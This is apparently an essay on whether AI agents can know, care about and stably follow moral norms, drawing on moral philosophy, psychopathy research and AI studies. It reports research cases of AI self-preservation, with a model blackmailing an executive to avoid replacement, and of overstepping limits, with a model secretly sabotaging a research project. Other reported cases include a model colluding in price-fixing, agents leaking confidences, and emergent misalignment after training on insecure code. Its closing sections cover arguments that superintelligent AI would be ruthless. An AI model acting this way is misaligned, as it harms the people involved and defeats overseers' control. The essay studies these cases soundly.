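Steering would show that the direction can affect the reply, but a strong enough push may put the network into a state it never reaches by itself. Similarly, an electrode can move a person's arm without revealing why she usually raises it. Disabling the direction is a better test of whether the agent normally relies on it. If the agent then starts telling customers about one another's illnesses, the representation was helping to prevent those disclosures.

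Even this does not show what activates the representation. It might respond to the fact that the woman told the company about her illness for a single purpose, or only to medical words. Disabling the representation would make the agent less discreet in either case.

Activation patching could help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could write two versions of the email thread with the same medical details. In one, the woman asks the company to keep her illness private. In the other, she asks it to explain her illness to any customer whose order is late because of her. The researchers would copy the activity that carries her permission from the second version into the first and see whether the agent now explains the delay to the man. As a control, they would do the same with an irrelevant difference, such as the day she wrote. If her permission changed the reply and the day did not,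 and the same held for secrets about divorce, debt or a planned surprise, then the agent's discretion would depend on the considerations that make discretion appropriate.

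## Whether ethical behaviour requires caring

Suppose the activation-patching experiment shows that the refrigerator company's agent keeps the sick woman's secret because she never agreed to share it. A critic could accept this and still object that the agent doesn't care what happens to her. How serious this objection is depends partly on an older dispute over whether anyone can judge an act wrong without caring at all.

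### Being moved by a moral judgment

When people change their minds about what is right, they usually change what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of Jones, who thinks abortion is wrong and protests outside a clinic. If Thomson persuades her that it isn't wrong, we would expect her to stop protesting.

Internalists explain this by holding that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation to act on it. They accept that the motivation may be weak, and that depression or weakness of will can defeat it. Externalists hold that a moral judgment moves people only if they also have a suitable desire, such as sympathy or a wish to do right. Nearly everyone has such a desire, so externalists also expect Jones to go home.

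Internalists and externalists disagree about the amoralist, who knows what is right and is completely unmoved by it. The externalist David Brink argued in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989) that we can imagine such a person without contradiction. Internalists reply that the amoralist isn't really making moral judgments. According to R. M. Hare, he uses moral words only in inverted commas. An unrepentant criminal who wants a shorter sentence tells the judge that he knows what he did was "wrong", meaning only that other people call it wrong. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), compared the amoralist to a woman blind from birth who has a device that lets her feel colours through her skin. She applies the word "red" as reliably as anyone, but it is doubtful whether she fully grasps what sighted people mean by it.

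Both comparisons suit a language model that has only been pretrained. It has learned when people call something wrong, and it can use the word as reliably as the blind woman uses "red". On Hare's view, its statement that the agent shouldn't mention the illness would report other people's morality. Brink could reply that the model might still be making a real moral judgment, because one can make such a judgment without being moved by it.

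Models may be motivated by their moral judgments, depending on what motivation means. Nobody knows how to check for a felt pull, but experiments can provide evidence of a tendency to act on a judgment when the opportunity comes. The agents tested by Goel and Gurevych disclosed much less after listing the norms that applied, so their judgments did motivate them in the second sense. Their earlier lapses seem more like thoughtlessness than amoralism. GPT-4's leaks despite an explicit instruction to protect privacy are a better candidate for amoralism, though weakness of will would produce the same behaviour.

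Internalists have also had to qualify their view to account for ordinary people who lose moral motivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who spends twenty years helping the sick and poor, decides that she has done enough, and loses all motivation to continue, though she still judges that she ought to. She isn't depressed, and she isn't using "ought" merely to report what other people think. Some philosophers therefore require only that her judgment be suitably connected to judgments that did motivate, such as her own earlier ones. Jon Tresan considers a communal version, on which a belief counts as moral only if beliefs with that content motivate people in the believer's community.

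The communal version of internalism would let a model hold moral beliefs without being moved by them, because the people whose judgments it learned were moved. But the model would have to count as a member of their community, and reading everything a community wrote doesn't obviously make it a member. The qualified versions of internalism are also hard to tell apart from externalism, since both allow a particular speaker to make a sincere moral judgment and feel nothing.

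Smith raised another objection to externalism. If people do right only because they want to do whatever is right, he argued, then a man who helps his friend cares about the friend's welfare only because morality requires it. Smith called this devotion to rightness a fetish. One could make the same objection to an agent trained to follow its developer's written principles, which might protect the sick woman only because the principles require it. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replied that a desire to be moral can lead someone to help, and that the desire to help can later operate independently. This resembles Aristotle's account of the child who starts by doing generous things under guidance. Her reply gives developers a reason to hope that training on principles could produce something better than devotion to the principles, but it doesn't show whether it has.

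### People who know and don't act

Some philosophers have looked for real amoralists. Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that people with damage to the ventromedial cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, are counterexamples to internalism. They do well on standard tests of intelligence and reasoning and make much the same moral judgments as other people, but they often fail to act on them. Most people's skin sweats slightly when they see emotionally charged pictures, but theirs doesn't, and Roskies took this as evidence that they have no motivation to act on their moral judgments.

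Her critics have variously argued that the patients lack moral concepts, that they use moral words only to report what other people call right or wrong, that they are motivated after all, and that their capacity to act is too damaged for their statements to count as moral judgments. The evidence is also indirect, because a patient who doesn't sweat in response to a picture may still have a motive to keep a promise. The range of replies shows how hard it would be to settle the same question about a model, which has no skin response to measure.

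Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, lack of remorse, deceit and often impulsiveness. Clinicians usually diagnose it with a checklist that gives a score out of 40. If psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care about others, then moral knowledge doesn't require caring, at least in humans.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other patients in British high-security hospitals. He gave them Turiel's test for children, with four stories about moral transgressions, such as hitting, and four about conventional ones, such as talking in class. Blair asked whether each act would still be wrong without a rule, how serious it was, and why it was wrong. The other patients distinguished moral from conventional transgressions, but the psychopaths tended not to. The psychopaths also mentioned the victim's suffering less often.

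Blair attributed the result to a lack of empathy, since someone who isn't troubled by a victim's distress has no reason to see hitting as different from breaking any other rule. But *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013) points out that people who saw all rules as conventions should have said that every act would be fine without a rule, whereas Blair's psychopaths said that even the conventional acts would still be wrong. Blair suggested that they were trying to look reformed to get out sooner. The other patients also wanted to get out, so the incentive doesn't by itself explain why only the psychopaths made this mistake. The psychopaths may have been keener to impress, or, as Blair thought, they may not have known which acts they could safely excuse.

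In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) removed much of this incentive. They told 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy that half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked which ones, so the prisoners couldn't call everything wrong. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did, though their IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

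Levy objects that the change altered the task. Blair had asked participants for their own opinions, while the new instructions in effect asked them to predict which acts most people would consider wrong even if no rule forbade them. Telling the prisoners that exactly half the acts belonged in each group also made the prediction easier. Levy reports that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variance in the answers, as one would expect if clever people were working out how others use the word "wrong". Prisoners who scored higher on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist still did worse. He infers that many psychopaths have learned about morality without believing it.

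A language model that treats hitting as a different kind of wrong from talking in class may likewise have learned only how people use the word "wrong", and it has had far more practice than Levy's clever prisoners.

Later studies have tried to separate people's own standards from their knowledge of other people's. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an experiment that asked some participants whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. Differences in both kinds of answer helped explain how people with more psychopathic traits responded. So their responses may be partly, but not entirely, due to a poor grasp of what society thinks.

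*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy et al., 2013) asked 102 students both "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" about ten moral dilemmas. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially emotional ones, more often said they would cause harm for a greater benefit, but their answers about what was acceptable didn't differ in this way. The study measured these traits by questionnaire and didn't observe what the students actually did. The pattern still fits the title of an earlier study of patients in a Dutch forensic hospital, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010).

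*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles and reveal little about how people judge causing distress. In its experiments, people with more psychopathic traits differed from others in their judgments about frightening people, but hardly at all in their judgments about causing physical harm. Perhaps anyone can learn that injuring people is wrong, while seeing what is wrong with frightening them depends more on being sensitive to fear. If so, lack of concern leaves gaps in moral knowledge where publicly stated rules give less help.

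### Whether indifference makes people less intelligent

Railton cited the poor foresight and weak impulse control of psychopaths as a sign that intelligence and concern for others have a common basis. Some of the evidence for these traits comes from a card game that Joseph Newman, Mark Patterson and David Kosson devised for *Response Perseveration in Psychopaths* (1987). Prisoners could win or lose a little money on each card and could stop whenever they liked. At first 90 per cent of the cards won, but the proportion fell by ten percentage points after every ten cards, until no cards won. Psychopaths tended to keep playing long after they had become more likely to lose than to win, and they lost more money than the other prisoners.

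In another version, the prisoners saw a record of their recent results and had to wait five seconds before the next card. The psychopaths then stopped about as sensibly as everyone else. They could evidently work out that they were losing, but didn't pause to consider it while absorbed in the game. This looks more like a failure of attention than a result of not caring about others, since the money they lost was their own.

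People with ventromedial damage have a similar problem. In a study by Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues (1994), participants drew 100 cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card, but occasional heavy losses produced a net loss of $250 for every ten cards. The other two paid only $50 a card but produced a net gain of $250 for every ten. Healthy people gradually moved to the lower-paying decks, while the patients kept returning to the decks that lost money. Damasio proposes that feelings normally warn people off bad choices before they can say why. If he is right, emotion does contribute to good planning, but the emotion in this case is fear of losing one's own money.

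Levy points to another deficit, arguing that psychopaths have trouble with mental time travel, the ability to imagine oneself in the past or future. Someone who barely experiences his own life as a whole that extends over time will not fully grasp what he takes from another person by ruining her life. Levy concludes that psychopaths can't intend the kind of harm that only persons can suffer, and so deserve much less blame. This is the best argument for a connection between foresight and concern, because on his account both involve the same ability.

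None of this shows that indifference itself impairs intelligence. Psychopaths can score normally or highly on IQ tests, and a single problem with attention or emotion could cause both the callousness and the bad gambling. Most of these studies also recruited prisoners, and callous people who plan well are less likely to be in prison.

The comparison with AI is weaker still. A psychopath lacks some human motives but has others, such as hunger, boredom and a wish for money and freedom, and these usually explain the harm he does. A language model may have no such motives. If it betrays a confidence, the cause is more likely to be the task it was given than a desire of its own. In people, callousness and poor impulse control may occur together because of how brains develop, whereas developers can train a model's planning separately from its treatment of people. Psychopathy research gives an example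 of knowledge without concern, but we can't use it to predict which other abilities a machine without concern would lack.

The prisoners made better choices when they had to wait and look at their results. Similarly, agents showed better discretion when they had to list the relevant norms. Both had the information but used it only when something made them attend to it. The causes may be entirely different, but in neither case can we safely infer indifference just from the failure to use the information.

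### Arguments that machines lack what morality needs

The American philosopher John Haugeland wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". His argument comes to this:

1. To understand guilt, shame or loyalty, one must care about what sort of person one is.
2. Computers don't care about what they are, or about anything else.
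3. So computers don't really understand what people say about such things.

Haugeland was thinking of programs that could not follow simple stories. Current models follow them easily and can explain why a character would be ashamed. That counts against the first premise if "understand" means being able to draw the right conclusions. Haugeland could answer that he meant something richer, but then he could no longer cite the machines' mistakes as evidence that they lack it.

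Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, bases a similar argument on sentience, which she defines as the capacity for subjective experience of pleasure and pain. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary physical duplicate of a person with no inner experience. Véliz's moral zombies give to charity and betray their friends as we do, but feel no empathy, guilt or remorse. She argues that they couldn't be moral agents:

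1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does.
2. Acting for a moral reason requires valuing what the reason is about.
3. A being that feels nothing can't value anything.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Véliz defends it by arguing that our experience of pain guides how we act. When we think of injuring someone, we remember what pain is like and flinch. If a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, Véliz doubts that the zombie, which has never felt pain, would move for that reason. She doesn't think sympathy requires having had the same experience, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

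The example works well for pain but less well for the sick customer's secret. If the man waiting for his order learns about her illness and never mentions it, it causes her no pain, yet the company has wronged her. Here an agent has to understand that she shared the fact for one purpose and would object to its use for another. Perhaps nobody could see why her objection matters without having minded something themselves, but Véliz's argument about pain doesn't establish this. It would also need the premise that concern for what people want depends on the capacity to feel.

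Some of Véliz's other evidence is out of date. She says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only programme it, and that an algorithm with moral objections to its work could at least shut itself down in protest. She had hiring programs and chess computers in mind. Chatbots can now change their answers when given a reason, and they often refuse requests on moral grounds. Developers trained them to refuse, so refusals don't prove that a model has values. But there is no longer an obvious difference between how people and algorithms respond to reasons, so Véliz has to rely more on her claim about feeling.

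Nobody can test that claim directly. She concedes that she can't prove algorithms aren't sentient, but puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks they are. This is reasonable, especially because a model trained on human writing would describe feelings whether or not it had any. Chakraborty (2018) is more confident, and says in *Can humanoid robots be moral?* that robots have no emotion, conscience or self-knowledge. He adds, following the philosopher Donald Davidson, that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it might be mistaken. That requirement is separate from feeling, and a model that corrects itself when somebody points out an error at least appears to meet it.

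Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser were writing about weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They argue as follows:

1. In grave matters such as killing in war, it is not enough to do the right thing. One should also do it for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires either beliefs and desires, or the ability to treat a consideration as counting in favour of an act.
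3. Machines have neither.
4. So even a machine that killed only legitimate targets would not be acting as it should.

To support the first premise, they imagine a racist who joins an army fighting a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's race. Even if he never broke a rule and shot only people whom any good soldier would shoot, most of us would still object to sending him. The example is powerful, but some of the objection may be to what he would do if the rules were relaxed or nobody was watching. A machine that hates nobody wouldn't pose that risk, although it would have no good motive either. It's also unclear how far the argument extends beyond killing, since few people would reject a reliable refrigerator agent for using its discretion without the right motive.

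The third premise is harder to assert about language models than it was about the weapons of 2015. If copying the woman's permission from one email thread into another changed what the agent told the man, her permission would in some sense count in the agent's decision. Purves and his co-authors could reply that her permission only caused the decision, and that treating something as a reason takes more. They would then have to explain what more it takes, and if they appealed to conscious feeling, their argument would depend on Véliz's premise.

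### Morality without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders deny that moral agency requires mental states, a position they call "mind-less morality". In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they call something an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change its own rules based on experience. It is a moral agent if its actions can also cause moral good or evil. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing child meets these conditions, even if it regards the search as a game.

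They distinguish being accountable for a good or bad result, which means being its source, from being responsible for it, which requires the right intentions. They think machines can be accountable without being responsible. They don't conclude that we should blame the dog or the program for what it does, and they think the appropriate response to a harmful program is to modify it, disconnect it or delete it.

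Véliz objects that morality is about evaluation, so it makes no sense to identify a moral agent without also holding it responsible. She also points out that tornadoes act without human help, though Floridi and Sanders could answer that a tornado doesn't learn from experience. Part of this dispute is over the term "moral agent". Floridi and Sanders have a good reason to want such a category, because a learning system can do harm that none of its makers intended or foresaw. But a company could use the word "agent" to shift the blame onto its software, which gives Véliz a good reason to resist it.

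Mark Coeckelbergh questions whether human morality depends on inner feelings as much as the critics assume. In *Moral Appearances* (2010), he accepts that robots lack emotions and that a robot that merely followed rules would be a kind of psychopath. But people have no direct access to one another's feelings. They respond to tears, tone of voice and apologies, and use these to build trust. Coeckelbergh suggests that robots that learned to appear emotional could take part in moral life in much the same way.

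This is a fair description of how people treat each other, but it makes a poor safeguard. People's appearances are a useful guide because they usually come from feelings that also affect what the person does next. A friend who apologises will usually take more care afterwards. A model can learn the words of an apology without learning to take more care, and the words then mislead people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the general tendency to perceive a mind behind language that sounds like it came from one, much as people see faces in clouds. The paper also separates attributing agency to a system, such as planning and self-control, from attributing experience, such as pain and pleasure, and evidence of agency is not evidence of experience.

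A more demanding reply is to define caring by what it does. On this view, caring about the sick woman means noticing unprompted whatever affects her, giving something up for her sake, and trying to put things right when they go wrong. An agent that cared in this sense would spot the problem in the email thread and accept that the man might cancel his order. If a colleague had already told him about the illness, the agent would ask the man to keep it to himself and would make sure the woman heard what had happened.

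Present agents often fail to notice risks to other people, and Goel and Gurevych's errands didn't test whether an agent would accept a worse result on its task for someone's sake or correct its mistakes. Evidence from inside a model could strengthen the case that it cares, but the kind of steering Yu and colleagues used can change what a model says about care without making it attend to anyone. Researchers would have to find a representation of the woman's interests that made the agent search the thread for risks to her, accept a worse result on its task and correct its mistakes. They would then have to show that the agent did less of all this when the representation was removed.

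Véliz would not accept even this as caring. She argues that instructions can only be proxies for moral reasons. A program told never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children, and each exception added to the rule would be another proxy. This is convincing about hand-written rules, but a trained network need not contain a list of exceptions. People also learn what matters through imperfect signs, such as a parent's frown. Véliz also objects that calling a machine a moral agent would let its makers avoid responsibility. That objection concerns the consequences of the label and gives no reason to think the machine doesn't care. A company could also accept the functional view and still be liable for its agent's mistakes.

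### Good conduct, credit and answerability

James Moor, an American philosopher of computing, proposed a classification of machines that helps to show where these arguments disagree. Véliz summarises his four classes:

- **Ethical impact agents** have ethical consequences, as almost any machine does.
- **Implicit ethical agents** have ethical safeguards in their design, like a cash machine that gives out the right money.
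- **Explicit ethical agents** can identify ethical problems and work out what to do about them.
- **Full ethical agents** can do this and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

The refrigerator company's agent belongs at least to the second class, since post-training has made it more careful than imitating raw text alone would have. The rubric experiment suggests that current models have much of what the third class requires, but they don't reliably identify problems that nobody has pointed out. Véliz claims that the third and fourth classes are the same, because only a sentient being could identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them. Her claim is partly empirical, because if an agent that showed no sign of feeling handled new cases as well as a thoughtful person, she would have to say either that it was sentient or that its responses were somehow inadequate.

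Moor's ladder can give the impression that a machine gains everything else as it climbs. Behaving well, deserving credit for it and being answerable for it often come apart, even among people and animals:

| Case | Behaves well? | Deserves credit? | Is answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee keeps the secret for the woman's sake | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An employee keeps it only for fear of dismissal | Yes | Little | Yes |
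| A careful employee leaks it because of a faulty address book | No | For her care | Yes, at least for an explanation |
| A search dog finds a lost child | Yes | Not moral credit | No |

Questions about internalism, sentience and right reasons matter most when deciding whether an agent deserves moral credit. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly holds that someone deserves praise for a right act only if she did it for the reasons that made it right. If Arpaly is right, an agent that keeps a woman's health information private because it detects medical vocabulary deserves no credit. It would have a better claim if it did so because of the woman's wishes, though anyone who thinks that reasons must be felt would reject that claim.

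Reliable conduct depends much less on caring. A cash machine reliably dispenses cash without caring whether customers get their money. But where nobody can list in advance what could go wrong, people rely on each other's concern to cover the cases the rules leave out. This is the best practical argument for wanting machines to care in the functional sense. Whether the machine also feels anything would make no difference to the sick woman's privacy, unless it turned out that a machine needed feelings to attend to the right things.

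Being answerable means that others can demand an explanation, assign blame and require a remedy. A language model can produce an explanation, but it has no money for compensation, and locking it up would not punish it if it values nothing. Companies have no feelings, as Railton observed of institutions, but they can be answerable because they have assets, officers and legal duties. After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay.

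## Whether learned norms become stable dispositions

Air Canada had to pay for what its chatbot told one passenger. A company in that position needs to know what its agent will do next month, when customers write things that nobody has tested, and one discreet email is little help in predicting this. If the refrigerator company's agent has a disposition to keep confidences, it should keep the sick woman's secret in all of these cases:

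- **Another role.** The company moves the agent from complaints to sales.
- **Another wording.** The man asks "What's the hold-up?" instead of "Why is my order late?"
- **A temptation.** He offers to buy forty refrigerators for his hotel if he hears the real reason.
- **An unfamiliar task.** A manager asks the agent to turn old emails into practice exercises for new staff.

Most people would fail some test of this kind. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those in a great hurry. Some philosophers, including John Doris, have concluded from such experiments that people's characters are much less stable than Aristotle supposed.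 But a disposition can be real without showing itself everywhere, as a fragile glass may survive a fall onto a carpet. We should therefore ask how much it takes to change the conduct. Giving in to the hotel order would be a recognisably human failing, but an agent whose conduct changed with the phrasing would hardly have a disposition at all.

### Morals that follow the prompt

An early experiment suggested that language models' norms were not very stable. In *Moral Mimicry* (2022), Gabriel Simmons assigned GPT-3 and other models of the time a liberal or conservative identity and had them explain why various acts were right or wrong. Their explanations tended to draw on the values that psychologists associate with each side, such as fairness for liberals and respect for authority for conservatives. Yu and colleagues cite the result as a sign that models fit their justifications to an identity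 instead of relying on a stable framework.

This may be too harsh. A model that speaks as a conservative on request is doing what it was asked to do, and a novelist who writes good speeches for both sides may still hold firm views of her own. The result would be more troubling if the values a model expressed in a role also changed what it did, or if models expressed different values when nobody had asked them to play a role.

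*Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) found that models gave fairly stable answers to a 30-question inventory of moral values, but that a prompt could change which values they put first. The change carried over to a donation task, in which models told to prioritise preventing harm gave 39 per cent less money than models told to prioritise loyalty.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested newer models without assigning them a role. It swapped political terms that name the same thing but are favoured by opposing camps, such as "estate tax" and "death tax". The swap alone reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of comparisons for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 4.2 per cent for three closed models. When the models wrote freely, a political assumption built into the question had an especially strong effect. Among the details a user might reveal,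 a stated ideology changed the answers most, far more than race, gender, age or education.

Some of this adjustment could be tact. A good teacher explains a tax differently to a socialist and a banker without changing her own view of it. The closed models were nearly that consistent, although counting reversals misses shifts too small to change which side a model takes.

### Stated values and actual choices

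Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they state when asked general questions with the decisions they make in detailed cases.

In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), people and models filled in a standard questionnaire about their values and then chose between actions in a series of scenarios. The match between declared values and choices was weak in both groups, so this kind of gap is not unique to machines.

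The same paper tested models on the same items in two ways, first telling them to select the action that best reflected a given value, then to adopt the persona of someone who held that value and act accordingly. Performance fell with the persona, by up to 6.6 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Post-training may have given the models a character that interfered with the assigned one, or the longer instruction may just have been harder to follow.

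Such tests may understate the problem. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) objects that earlier measures make it easier to act consistently by mentioning the value in the prompt and offering a list of options. Anthropic describes a less artificial case in an assessment of its own models. Claude Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical when asked about it, but in a business simulation where price-fixing was profitable, it took part and gave a rationalisation for doing so.

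### Training a character

If pretraining enables a model to play many characters, developers have to use post-training to make it play one of them reliably. They have tried roughly three methods, often in combination.

The oldest method is to reward answers that people rate highly. This goes beyond imitation, because a model can learn to give better answers than most of those in its training text. But a rating doesn't record why an answer was good, so this method can reward a model for avoiding medical words as easily as for keeping a confidence.

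Written principles can cover cases that human raters never saw. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model evaluates its own answers against a list of principles, and training then favours the answers that fit them better. A principle about keeping confidences, for example, applies to someone's divorce as well as their illness.

The third way is to describe a whole character and give reasons for its values. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 is the best-known example. In it, Anthropic addresses the model directly, explains most of what it asks for, and favors good judgment over strict rules, but keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic also asks the model not to undermine human oversight, because training might have given the model bad values without anyone noticing.

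Its case against relying on rules is that a model may learn more from them than the rules themselves. Suppose developers train a model to recommend professional help whenever someone mentions their feelings, even when this does the person no good. The model might learn only that rule, or it might learn that it is the sort of assistant that protects itself before it helps anyone, and act that way when giving tax advice too. On this account, as in Aristotle's view of habit, practice forms character, and it can form the wrong one.

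Anthropic's document states an aim but doesn't establish whether reasons work better than rules. Fukui (2026), in *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, studied a version of this question in more than 600 simulations. In each, ten agents, all copies of one model, talked for 16 turns while a scripted facilitator moved from harmless topics to sexual pressure, shaming and threats of exclusion. The agents could speak to the group, whisper to one another or write private thoughts. Their instructions took one of four forms: no ethical guidance, rules alone, the same rules with reasons, or an appeal to character that called the agent "a thoughtful, empathetic person".

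Earlier work by Fukui found that bare rules widened the gap between what Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote privately and how it behaved in public, at least in Japanese, and that adding reasons narrowed the gap. The new study confirmed this for Llama in Japanese but for none of the other three models. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average gap was widest with reasons and narrowest with the appeal to character. This might suggest that reasons don't always help, but none of the planned comparisons for Sonnet remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

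Fukui also counted phrases that suggest deliberation, such as "from her perspective". In English, Sonnet averaged 43.7 of them per agent and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 4.0, although GPT-4o mini repeated the wording of its instructions at least as faithfully as the others. Fukui, a psychiatrist who works with sex offenders, compares this with prisoners who master the vocabulary of a treatment programme without changing. The comparison is apt, but counting phrases is a crude way to detect whether a model has learned more than vocabulary. Sonnet also wrote two and a half times as much as GPT-4o mini. Per thousand characters, it used about four times as many of these phrases, and Alibaba's Qwen3 used more than either. Fukui calls the measures exploratory. The study also varied only the prompts given to trained models, so it can't show what happens when reasons shape the training.

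### What a little bad code can do

Stronger evidence that training forms something like character comes from an experiment that produced a bad character. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humanity. The original model never did so on the same questions.

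*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models. It did not appear when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The last result is the most informative because the code was just as insecure, but the user's request implied that the assistant was helping to teach security rather than sabotaging a stranger's program.

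This suggests an explanation in terms of personas. Training made the saboteur's replies more probable, and the simplest way to do this was to make the network more like the kind of character who would write them, including that character's opinions on other subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) supports this explanation. It identifies a feature inside GPT-4o that was active for morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening or weakening the feature changed how badly the model behaved. Training on a few hundred examples of good conduct undid most of the damage.

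*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead favours the explanation that the narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training. Both accounts may be partly right. But erosion alone would probably leave a model that agrees to anything, and Betley's team found that their models behaved differently from ones trained to comply with harmful requests. Their models were malicious without being asked to be, which is easier to explain if they had acquired a bad character than if they had only lost their safety training.

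Training GPT-4o on a few thousand insecure programs changed how it talked about humanity. This is hopeful in one respect, because it suggests that conduct in one area is connected with conduct in others, and good examples might spread in the same way, as Anthropic's constitution relies on them to do. It is also discouraging, because an apparently technical exercise spoiled the decent character that earlier training had given the model. A programmer whose employer made her write insecure code for a month might become cynical about her job, but she would be unlikely to start recommending that humans be enslaved, as GPT-4o did.

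I think both conclusions are correct, because one concerns generality, or how far a lesson spreads, and the other concerns stability, or how easily a later lesson displaces it. Betley and colleagues also altered the network itself rather than tempting it to misbehave. A model could be vulnerable to retraining and still behave consistently as long as nobody retrains it.

Developers have also had some success in training models to resist temptation. In one simulated company, Claude Opus 4 faced replacement and tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that, after changes to training, several later models never attempted blackmail in the same test, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). The company warned that the models may have known about the test beforehand and that the result didn't guarantee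 good conduct elsewhere. In a new simulation from a follow-up study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with a research project without permission in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11. The researchers had picked scenarios likely to produce failures, so these numbers can't be used to rank the models. They do show why a perfect score on a well-known test is weak evidence of how a model will behave on unfamiliar tasks.

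### Whether decency would survive greater ability

Even a stable character might not last if developers made models much more capable. Steven Byrnes argues that it wouldn't in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. He mainly has in mind a future kind of AI based on reinforcement learning, and he agrees that present language models are not ruthless. His argument has six steps:

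1. An AI that could found companies or invent new sciences would not be acting at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work.
2. In practice there are two explanations. Either the AI copies what skilled people do, or it searches for actions that lead to the outcomes it prefers.
3. An AI that copies people also copies their decency, since most people aren't ruthless.
4. Copying can't take an AI far beyond what people have already worked out.
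5. An AI that searches for outcomes is ruthless by default, because the search accepts any means that works.
6. So an AI far beyond human ability will be ruthless, unless somebody discovers how to prevent it.

Byrnes supports the fifth step with the experience of programmers who build such systems. Reinforcement learning tends to turn mild aims into extreme ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes "make the human's happiness as certain as possible", perhaps by drugging the human, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". The agent that keeps a customer's secret only when she could discover a leak has learned a rule like the one about getting caught.

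For the fourth step, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented writing, science and industry with nobody to copy, but Byrnes thinks present language models couldn't. They would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would accumulate, so they would have to judge ideas by whether they worked. Over the centuries, the search for what works would replace the original human text as the main influence on the models.

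A commenter on the post pointed out that people also search for what works, and that their social instincts usually keep the search from becoming ruthless. If a machine could imitate the way people invent things, it might also imitate those instincts. Byrnes answers that models don't learn how to invent things by imitating people. He argues that a model that read the diaries of a thousand people studying a branch of mathematics for a month would learn the mathematics and the usual misconceptions, but not the general process of learning something new. This claim is about how language models learned in early 2026, and new systems could overturn it more easily than the rest of his argument.

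The same commenter noted that recent models receive more and more reinforcement learning. Byrnes maintains that their abilities still come almost entirely from pretraining, though he concedes that this isn't obvious. If he is wrong, models would already have gained much of their skill by optimising for outcomes without becoming thoroughly ruthless, which counts against the fifth step of his argument. But the pressure he describes would also already be acting on whatever decency they took from human writing.

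In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes argues that what he calls "Approval Reward" keeps people decent when nobody is watching. People feel good when someone they are with is pleased with them, and also when they imagine that an absent person would be pleased. Byrnes thinks this makes them proud of following a norm in private. If a robot's owner instead secretly pressed a reward button whenever he noticed the robot following a rule, Byrnes expects that the robot would come to want to be noticed following the rule, without caring about the rule itself.

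Ratings in post-training are uncomfortably similar to that button, because raters can reward only what they notice. But a language model starts from the writing of people who have these instincts, and Byrnes agrees that it shows some of the resulting behaviour. Pessimists consider that behaviour fake or brittle, and Byrnes says he doesn't know whether they are right.

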